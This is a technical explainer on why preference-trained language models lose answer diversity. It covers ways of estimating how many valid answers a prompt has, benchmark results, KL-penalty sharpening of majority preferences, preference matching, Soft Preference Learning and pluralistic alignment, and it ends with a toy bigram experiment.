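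A task with one checkable answer, such as finding the sum of the primes below 20, still allows many solution methods and wordings. Technical tasks also often have more than one correct solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) mentions program synthesis and the discovery of new molecules as examples.

A small change to the prompt can move a task from one type to another. "Name the largest Spanish-speaking country" has one answer, and "name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty. Extra information also reduces the number of valid answers. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) listed every logical rule that fitted the results of deleting six yeast genes singly and in pairs. The list shrank as they added results for more pairs.

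Jain and colleagues tested their categories on 22 people, who judged whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half the people saw a definition specific to the task and half saw a general one, and the two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90. Language-model judges given the task-specific definition had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes of the group that saw the general definition. Correlations with those votes were lower for word overlap (0.63) and for similarity between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning (0.78). The study had only 15 pairs per category and left out mathematical problem-solving.

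It is unclear how often users ask for something with many valid answers. Two papers reached opposite conclusions using WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) started with 37,426 short English queries and ended up with 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended ones, so about 75% of the combined total were open-ended. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) states that the vast majority of WildChat prompts do not allow several valid answers.

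Different definitions probably explain part of this gap. Jiang, Chai and colleagues count requests to explain a concept as open-ended, and these make up 23.6% of their open-ended queries. Zhang and colleagues wanted prompts that a room full of people would answer in many different ways. A developer therefore can't rely on either figure and should classify a sample of the prompts that the model will receive.

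### Why token entropy doesn't count answers

Low token entropy is weak evidence that a task has few answers. If token entropy averages 0.05 nats over a 1,000-token response, the sequence entropy is 50 nats, equivalent to about $5 \times 10^{21}$ equally likely responses. These might all be different wordings of the same answer. The average can also stay low when a response includes a choice among many different answers.

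Human writing is a better standard of comparison for a model's entropy than zero. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's token entropy with its *log loss* on human text, which is the average of $-\ln(\text{probability})$ over the tokens people wrote. The two are equal in a well-calibrated model. The comparison covers Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. Models with only pretraining had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer because the models' errors accumulated. Further training to follow instructions lowered the entropy, and the largest models trained this way had too little.

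Entropy therefore doesn't show how many valid answers a task has, because mistakes can raise it and losing the variety found in human text can lower it.

### Estimating the effective number of answers

A direct estimate takes four steps.

1. Sample many responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, at temperature 1.
2. Discard the invalid ones.
3. Group the rest by meaning, using a rule chosen in advance.
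4. Find each group's share $p_g$ of the valid responses and compute

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_g p_g \ln p_g\Big)$$

This is the *effective number of answers*, which equals the actual number when all the answers are equally common. In the five-answer example, the valid answers A, B and C have shares of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so the effective number is 2.86.

The reference policy is the right model to sample because a weak KL penalty preserves the shares of its valid answers when their rewards are equal, so the effective number also describes the objective's optimum. When rewards are unequal, the shares should be computed after multiplying each valid response's weight by $e^{r/\beta}$. With the graded rewards from the same example, the effective number is 2.96 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.00 at $\beta = 0.01$. At very small $\beta$, a few high-scoring samples dominate the estimate and make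 it unreliable.

A low result can also mean that the reference policy gives little or no probability to some good answers. For example, the earlier shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an effective number of 1.12. Comparing the result with a complete list of answers, or with answers from people and other models, can show which explanation applies.

#### Too few samples

Small samples make the estimate too low. Ten samples can't contain more than ten groups of answers. If a prompt has 50 equally likely valid answers, ten samples will contain about nine of them on average, and 100 samples about 43.

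McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this bias by comparing estimates from ten samples with estimates from 100. They adapted corrections from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. These corrections use $f_1$, the number of groups that appear exactly once among $n$ samples. The estimated *coverage*, the share of the distribution that belongs to groups already seen, is

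$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose ten valid responses fall into five groups of sizes 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The estimated coverage is 0.7, so the estimated number of groups is $5/0.7$, or about 7. The Chao–Shen estimator, a standard correction to the entropy, raises the effective number of groups from 4.1 to 6.1. If all ten responses fall into different groups, the estimated coverage is zero and the correction fails. Collecting more samples until few groups contain only one response is safer than relying on a large correction.

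McCabe and colleagues' version of the correction helped most on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each. Across five models, it reduced the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8.

They wanted to detect unreliable responses, so they grouped every response, valid or not, and treated high entropy as a warning. A model could trigger that warning without making a mistake if the question had many right answers. Discarding invalid responses before grouping makes the entropy reflect only the variety among valid answers.

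#### Choosing the grouping rule

The grouping rule can change the result more than the sample size does. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 responses to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 from each of 15 models. A language model then labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

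Automatic clustering was even less consistent. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three algorithms to the embeddings of 2,150 responses that 43 other models gave to a nearly identical prompt. One algorithm found 42 clusters, another five and the third four. A language model labelled 90.2% of the same responses as including a river.

Exact rules also involve a choice about which answers count as different. One task in *HypoSpace* is to find logical expressions with two yes-or-no inputs. The rule merges expressions that differ only in simple ways, such as "x and y" and "y and x", but otherwise treats different structures as different hypotheses. Two inputs allow only 16 patterns of output, so any count above 16 includes expressions that always give the same results as each other. Counting these separately is reasonable if the structure represents a biological mechanism, but not if only the predictions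 matter.

Zhang and colleagues count two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different names count as one. A trained classifier applies the rule, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs.

If each comparison had an independent 21% chance of being wrong, ten rewordings of one answer would count as about two answers on average, and ten different answers would count as about five. Real errors are not that regular, but classifier errors could easily explain a small difference between two models' scores.

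#### Deciding what is valid

Open-ended tasks have no complete checker, so the person running the test has to choose a quality threshold. Human ratings collected by Jiang, Chai and colleagues are useful evidence for this choice. The ratings cover 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, with 25 ratings per response. Individual raters often disagreed, but different responses often had similar average ratings, which suggests that several were about equally good.

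Reward models did not reliably reproduce these near-ties. Their scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating when the comparison included only responses of similar quality. Some weakening is inevitable, since narrowing the range of ratings lowers a correlation. These errors still matter because a small $\beta$ turns slight reward gaps between equally good answers into very large differences in probability.

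### What happens when many answers are known to be valid

*HypoSpace* removes most of the uncertainty about which answers are valid, because its tasks are small enough for a program to list them all. In one task, the model proposes diagrams of cause and effect that fit the results of experiments. In another, it proposes arrangements of stacked blocks that match a view from above. For each problem, Chen and colleagues usually request as many proposals as there are valid answers. They measure *recovery*, the share of valid answers that the model finds.

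In the largest versions, every proposal from three leading models of 2025 was valid, but the models found only part of the set.

| Model | Recovery, 160 valid diagrams | Recovery, 125 valid arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok 4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

These results show that a task can have more than 100 correct answers and that a perfect validity score can hide missing ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's output on a few of many good answers. Their own formula makes that less certain. If a model draws $N$ independent samples from $M$ valid answers with probabilities $p_h$, its expected recovery is

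$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_h \left(1-(1-p_h)^N\right)$$

With $N = M = 160$, sampling from a perfectly even distribution would find 63% of the answers on average. Two of the three models recovered more than this. If five answers instead held 95% of the probability, 160 samples would find at most 13 different answers on average, or 8%.

In Chen and colleagues' formulation, the model receives its earlier proposals, so its answers are not independent samples. This explains how GPT-5 found 99% of the answers on smaller problems. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model avoids repeating itself when given its previous answers. It doesn't measure the policy's entropy for a single prompt, which requires separate samples without that history.

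*NoveltyBench* takes ten separate samples from each model per prompt. Its 1,100 prompts include requests for a riddle, a capital city in Africa and a car recommendation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 different answers per prompt, GPT-4o gave 2.88 and Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74. These counts include poor answers. When Zhang and colleagues combined novelty with quality, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

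People gave more varied answers than most of the models, so the models' low counts aren't due to a shortage of valid answers. The human answers came from eight of the benchmark's authors. They expected their similar backgrounds to make their answers less varied than the general public's, but they also knew what the benchmark was for.

*Artificial Hivemind* measures similarity instead of counting answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 prompts that people had confirmed to be open-ended. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of responses to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, and that 20–32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. *Artificial Hivemind* found more similarity than this, so some repetition is real, but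 an average of 0.8 doesn't mean a model has only one idea.

### Learning from one correct answer per question

Training data often includes only one correct answer to each question, even when many others would be acceptable. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) ask what a model can learn from such data if users need only one correct answer. They assume that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a known, finite set, and that the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way.

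The usual training method, *maximum likelihood*, selects the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail in this setting. Suppose there are two possible marking rules. The true one accepts 11 answers, the false one accepts 10, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. Suppose also that the model must spread its probability evenly over the answers its chosen rule accepts. The false rule gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/10, compared with 1/11 for the true rule, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The resulting model is right only 10% of the time, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help.

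A model that can copy the observed answers would succeed on this question. But training such a model by maximum likelihood can fail on questions outside the training data, because the demonstrations don't determine how it should answer them.

Joshi and colleagues' alternative starts by giving every possible marking rule the same weight. For each question, the learner gives the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight, then receives a correct answer. It discards every rule that rejects that correct answer. It also doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects its own answer, although it gets no feedback on whether its answer was wrong.

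The total weight starts at $|\mathcal{R}|$, the number of rules, and never increases, because the learner always chooses the answer with the most weight behind it. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake, reaching $2^M$ after $M$ mistakes. Since this can't exceed the total weight, the learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, or nine if there are 1,000 rules. The number of correct answers per question does not affect this limit.

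This result supports aiming for one answer even when many are correct. The learner's policy is deterministic at each step, and it can match the demonstrator's success rate without matching the variety of the demonstrator's answers. But the method is not a practical training algorithm. If the set of marking rules contained every neural network with a million 32-bit parameters, the learner would have to track up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ weights, and the limit would allow 32 million mistakes.

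### Whether the ideal model should be deterministic

Korbak and colleagues claim that nobody would want a model that writes only the single best text. Algebra can't settle this, because the claim is about what people should want from a model. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a reply to Korbak, arguing that developers should often aim for zero entropy. He reasoned that a model should give the output that looks best given what it believes, and that choosing at random doesn't improve the output.

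Christiano accepted that variety is sometimes useful, but thought the reward should include it in those cases. For example, a model could be rewarded for solving a problem that all earlier attempts had failed to solve, so an answer similar to those attempts would be worth less. He saw staying close to the original model as a workaround, useful mainly because it maintains exploration and gives the reward model time to keep up with the policy.

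Korbak replied that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that human text contains knowledge and values that a learned reward could miss. He also thought the disagreement depended on whether people want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution of texts.

If a factual question has one correct answer, and a model assigns 60% probability to one candidate and 40% to another, always giving the first is right 60% of the time. Sampling in proportion to those probabilities is right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so Christiano's position is stronger for this kind of question. Repeated sampling does reveal the model's uncertainty, but a deterministic model could output its confidence along with its answer.

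When a model makes ten parallel attempts at a hard problem, however, varying the approach helps. Suppose there are two approaches, only one works, and the model again gives them chances of 60% and 40%. If all ten attempts use the more promising approach, the chance of success is 60%. If each attempt independently chooses an approach with those same probabilities, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%. The best split for independent attempts is about 51–49, so the best policy is neither deterministic nor matched to the model's beliefs.

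The policy needs randomness only because its attempts are identical and can't coordinate. If each attempt had a number, a deterministic policy could assign five attempts to each approach and guarantee success. Joshi and colleagues extend their learner in a similar way, choosing each answer to cover possibilities the earlier ones missed. This supports Christiano's view that the reward should describe the whole set of attempts. But optimizing each attempt separately would give the worst of these results. The models in *HypoSpace* also repeated answers even when they could see their earlier ones.

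Both positions have a weakness when the task is to suggest story ideas. If 1,000 people each ask for one idea, a deterministic model gives them all the same one, even if twenty others are almost as good. A reward that scores each response separately can't detect this repetition, even if everyone has the same tastes. Christiano's solution would require scoring many responses together, which requires a reliable way to measure whether two ideas differ. The 79% accuracy of the *NoveltyBench* classifier shows that such a measure is hard to build.

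Staying close to the reference policy requires no such measure, but it preserves only the variety the reference policy already has. If 85% of its metaphors for time involve a river, a weak KL penalty with equal rewards leaves that share unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues tried asking for less predictable metaphors instead. Among the responses they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

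## Checking what happens when people disagree

Several answers to a prompt can also be valid because people want different things. One person may think a city should close more streets to cars while another thinks it shouldn't, and neither is mistaken. Survey data suggest that such splits are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. In 56.8% of the question–country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support.

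### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry reward gap that reproduces this split is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ makes A $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as B. This is the same formula used for the 55% preference under DPO.

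At $\beta = 1$, the ratio is 1.5 and the model gives A 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model gives A 98% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, B would appear about once in $4 \times 10^{17}$ samples.

The reward model in this example reproduces the raters' split exactly, and the choice of $\beta$ alone turns a 60% share into near-certainty. Even a 51% share becomes 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that with no regularization, a tiny shift in opinion from just under half to just over flips the policy from never giving an answer to always giving it. They show that the same happens in Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which uses no reward model and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other.

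An uneven reference policy causes a separate distortion. At $\beta = 1$, if the reference policy gives A 80%, the trained model gives it 86%. If the reference policy gives A only 20%, the model gives it 27%, and the less popular answer comes out ahead. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.23 would bring A from 27% to 60%, its share among people. But when the reference policy starts at 80%, every positive $\beta$ leaves A above 80%. A single $\beta$ therefore can't match people's shares across many prompts.

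### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the model gives almost no weight to minority preferences. They attribute this mainly to the reference policy. For each prompt in their data, they sampled two responses and measured how the reference policy divided its probability between them. The split was usually close to 100–0, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length causes the uneven split, since each added token lowers a text's probability.

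Their remedy begins with a condition on the optimal policy. A policy is *preference matching* if

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry split, so 60% support gives a 60% probability. Xiao and colleagues require it only for prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer. They then look for a regularizer $R$, a function of the response's own probability, that makes this policy the optimum of $\sum_y \pi(y)\,[r(y) + R(\pi(y))]$. Setting the derivative equal to a multiplier gives

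$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = \text{constant}$$

Under the matching policy, $r(y)$ equals $\ln \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this, and noticing that $R + \pi R'$ is the derivative of $\pi R$, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\ln \pi + \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

Neither constant affects the optimum. When the regularizer is averaged over the policy's responses, $C_1$ adds a fixed amount and $C_2/\pi$ adds $C_2$ once per possible response, so neither contribution depends on the policy. The remaining term, $-\ln \pi$, averages to the entropy, so the regularizer is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

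On real text, this objective has the usual problem with entropy bonuses: nearly all strings are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues measured *perplexity*, the inverse of the typical probability of a token. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of 2,344 with this objective, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B was damaged less, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48.

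The main experiments therefore use a *conditional* version of the regularizer. If the reference probability of a response is above a threshold, the regularizer is $-\ln \pi(y)$ as before. Below the threshold, it is $-\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, an ordinary KL term. At the optimum, responses above the threshold appear in the proportions the reward model assigns them, while nonsense stays about as rare as in the reference policy.

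To test this, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per test prompt and computed the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's probability splits over the pair. The average improved by 29% on Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% on OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Both the experiments and the definition of the split that the policy should match divide the reward model's scores by $\beta$. The 41% comes from runs with $\beta = 0.1$, where a 60% preference in the original scores becomes 98% in the target. Xiao and colleagues argue that the rescaled scores may be closer to people's true preferences. The conditional method also lowered the entropy of OPT-1.3B in every setting they tried, which is odd for a method derived from an entropy bonus. It also more than doubled the length of that model's responses, to averages between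 229 and 257 tokens. If responses became more uniform in length, that alone would have made the splits less extreme.

The thresholds, which range from 0.1 to 0.5, are also puzzling, because a 200-token response has a probability of 0.1 only if its typical token has a probability of about 99%. The code probably applies the threshold to individual tokens, but the theorem covers only whole responses.

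A more basic limitation is that the condition matches shares of texts instead of shares of opinions. Suppose opinion A has 10 good wordings and opinion B has 100, and 60% of people prefer any wording of A to any wording of B. The matching policy makes each wording of A 1.5 times as likely as each wording of B, so the total probability of A is 15/115, or about 13%.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines whether a method like NLHF could match preferences with a different payoff. It proves that no smooth payoff learned from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique solution that matches the target, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) connects preference collapse to overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, where aligned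 models put nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it is correct. Further fine-tuning on subject knowledge reduced this overconfidence.

Pairwise comparisons may not even contain enough information to recover the shares. Kim and colleagues prove this for *random dictatorship*, the rule that gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. If half of the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison is a 50–50 tie and B is nobody's favorite. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but B is the favorite of half the population. Preference matching gives each answer one third in both cases, which matches neither set of first-choice shares. Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee, that each answer's probability is at least some fraction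 of its share of first choices.

The reward model can also fail at an earlier step. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a type of reward model that can fit each person's choices may still be unable to fit the population's combined choices.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL regularizer for giving too much weight to majority opinions. They note that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises each opinion's share to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80% share becomes 99.9999%.

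The KL penalty is only partly to blame, because without it the model would never give the minority answer. The problem, as with DPO, is that one coefficient sets both how strongly the penalty pulls the model toward the reference policy and how sharply the model responds to preferences. The KL penalty combines the entropy bonus that MMPO drops with a penalty for *cross-entropy*, $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is high when the policy writes text that is improbable under the reference policy.

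Soft Preference Learning, which is a different method from Soft Preference Optimization, gives the two terms separate weights:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If a share $p$ of people prefers answer $y$, the optimal policy gives $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives standard RLHF, while $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives preference matching. H-DPO separates the same two terms to sharpen the model. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives answer A, which 60% of people prefer, under three reference policies.

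| Objective | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 80% | Reference gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 0.12$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 88% | 94% | 79% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60% | 63% | 57% |
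| Preference matching | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, so at high temperatures the model soon samples an absurd token. Flattening the distribution over whole responses preserves their ranking, so the best response stays the most probable.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a DPO-style version of this objective, with $\beta$ = 0.1, and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared the trade-off between quality and diversity using nine pairs of measures. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine pairs, and on six it did better than every sampling method they tried.

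They also tested mathematics problems, with up to 128 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$ | $\alpha/\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K hard, 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K hard, 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH hard, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MATH hard, 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
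| GSM8K medium, 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH medium, 128 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

Extra diversity helped only on hard problems when the model had many attempts, and the best ratio differed between the two datasets. On GSM8K, a ratio of 1.2 did worse than plain DPO. The advantage also became inconsistent when both methods used min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one.

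On multiple-choice questions, higher ratios made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, with little change in accuracy. On 60 political statements, a ratio of 2 produced a wider spread of agreement and disagreement than DPO did. Slocum and colleagues didn't compare that spread with the views of any real population, so the result doesn't show that the model represents views in proportion to how many people hold them.

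The settings that worked well are far from proportional. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratios of 1.1 and 1.2 from the mathematics tests still turn 60% support into about 97%. Slocum and colleagues say the method works best between standard training and $\alpha = 1$, because quality declines as the ratio rises.

### What a losing answer's score leaves out

Both methods take people's choices as given. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that those choices may already leave out important information. If training keeps only the winning response to each prompt, the target doesn't show whether people found a missing response unacceptable or found it acceptable but liked another one more. They call this loss *preference-validity compression*. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes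 Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. A target of "1957" treats "1963" as no better than a random year.

The argument also applies to comparisons that record exact shares. B might lose 60–40 because everyone accepts both answers but more people prefer A, or because B is false and only 60% of raters noticed. In both cases, the reward gap is 0.41, preference matching would keep B at 40%, and a small $\beta$ would remove B.

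In their own study, Chua and colleagues asked Malaysian participants whether each response to a prompt was acceptable, instead of making them choose one. The study used 107 prompts on local topics, with three responses per prompt. Three people from a pool of 20 judged the responses to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won a majority, so keeping only one would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted.

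That percentage is weak evidence of shared but differing viewpoints, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The written justifications are better evidence. On a prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a response with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business norms. Those two valued the explanation of that tension, which is a reason to keep the response even though fewer judges accepted it.

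### Reasons not to match shares

If B is false, a model that matches the raters' shares still gives B 40% of the time. Random mistakes by raters cause the same problem. Suppose A is better for everyone, but each rater chooses wrongly 40% of the time. The data again split 60–40, but the sharpened policy is right 98% of the time and the matching policy only 60%. Researchers disagree about whether diverse preferences or noise better explains real data. Xiao and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between trained raters as a sign of diverse preferences. Slocum and colleagues cite the same rate for their own training data and note that much of it is probably noise.

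When the disagreement is real and each user receives one answer, matching satisfies 52% of users, while always giving A satisfies 60%. The arithmetic is the same as for an uncertain factual question. Shi and colleagues consider it natural to require that a model always give the *Condorcet winner*, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. With a 60–40 split, that means giving A every time, so no policy can meet this requirement and also match shares. The argument for matching has to be about fairness, since always giving A fails the same 40% of people every time. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable compromise between matching shares and giving the Condorcet winner.

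Someone also has to decide whose shares count. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists all users, a local community, experts and historically marginalized groups as possible populations, and adds that opinion data can reflect existing inequalities and go out of date. A model can also match the whole population's shares while being wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that knows each user's group but reverses the two figures still produces the correct overall share of 50%.

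### One view at random or several in one answer

A person who asks whether the city should close more streets to cars may want one considered reply. A model that matches shares would argue for closure to one user and against it to the next, and neither would learn that the other view exists. Wu and Bodhwani call this aim *distributional pluralism*, because the variety appears only across many responses. They contrast it with *Overton pluralism*, in which a single answer presents the range of views that people support. (A third kind, *steerable pluralism*, means following a perspective that the user specifies.)

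A low-entropy assumption harms distributional pluralism, which requires a spread-out policy, but it need not harm Overton pluralism. A model could give the same balanced answer every time, with zero entropy, and still present every view. If raters prefer balanced answers to one-sided ones, a small $\beta$ even helps. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that standard alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, since longer answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that teaches even a small model to present multiple perspectives directly.

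The two aims need different tests. For a single answer, Wu and Bodhwani measure *coverage*, the fraction of supported views that the answer includes, and *validity*, the fraction of its views that people actually support. An answer that includes two of three supported views along with two that nobody holds has a coverage of 67% and a validity of 50%. Without the validity score, a model could improve its result just by listing more views. For a distribution, the test compares the model's shares with people's, but the overall error can be small even when the model leaves out a minority view. If people split 70–20–10 and the model splits 70–30–0, only 10 percentage points are misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

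In-answer pluralism doesn't suit every task. A model that simulates survey respondents has to choose one option at a time, and a story can't have every ending. A list of views also doesn't show how common each one is unless the answer includes that information.

Another option is to generate several answers and let the user choose. Variety then helps, as it does with repeated attempts at a hard problem. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, the best policy with two independent samples is to generate A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. On average, 76% of users then get their favorite, compared with 60% if the model always gives A. With three samples, the best split is about 55–45.

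Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove a general version. With $k$ independent samples from a suitable policy, a random user will prefer at least one of them to any competing model's single answer with probability at least $k/(k+1)$, which is 80% for four samples. No method can guarantee more in general. NLHF is optimal for one sample, but it can collapse onto the majority's favorite, and in some cases extra samples leave its guarantee at about 50%. Coordinating the answers to include one of each kind would again do better on the 60–40 question, but Cai and Zheng prefer independent samples because they can be generated in parallel and because training a model to produce whole sets of answers is harder.

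## Why training can end narrower than the objective's optimum

An objective can have a spread-out optimum and still produce a narrow model, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with the numbers 1 and 2. This can happen because the network cannot represent the target, because gradient ascent favors answers that are already common, or because a limited number of samples misses the rare ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual symptom is *entropy collapse*, a rapid fall in the policy's token entropy during training.

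### When the model cannot represent the target

Every family of models excludes some distributions. If the target is one of them, the objective selects the available policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence to it. For a policy that gives a valid answer with probability $\mu$, that divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{\mu}{\beta} + \ln Z$$

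Each additional percentage point of validity lowers the divergence by $0.01/\beta$, which is 0.1 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, 1 nat at 0.01 and 10 nats at 0.001. Dropping valid answers affects only the first term. For example, keeping three of nine equally likely valid answers raises that term by $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. At a small $\beta$, the best available policy is therefore the one with the fewest wrong answers, even if it drops most of the valid ones. This tendency is called *mode seeking*.

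Dymetman gives an example with two policies for the five-answer prompt. One gives valid answers 93% of the time and keeps A, B and C in their reference proportions. The other gives valid answers 98% of the time but puts 88% of the probability on C. If only these two were available, the varied policy would score higher on the objective when $\beta$ is above about 0.064, and the concentrated one would score higher when $\beta$ is below that.

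Dymetman argues that training is likely to lead a language model to repeat one valid response rather than match the filtered model. Repeating one response only requires the model to make one token nearly certain at each step, while matching the filtered model requires it to coordinate its probabilities at every point where valid responses branch.

A toy experiment shows the effect. A response consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The reference policy is valid about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a *bigram* model, in which the third token can depend on the second but not on the first, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman computed the objective exactly, without sampling, and trained the policy by gradient ascent, starting from the reference.

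| $\beta$ | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

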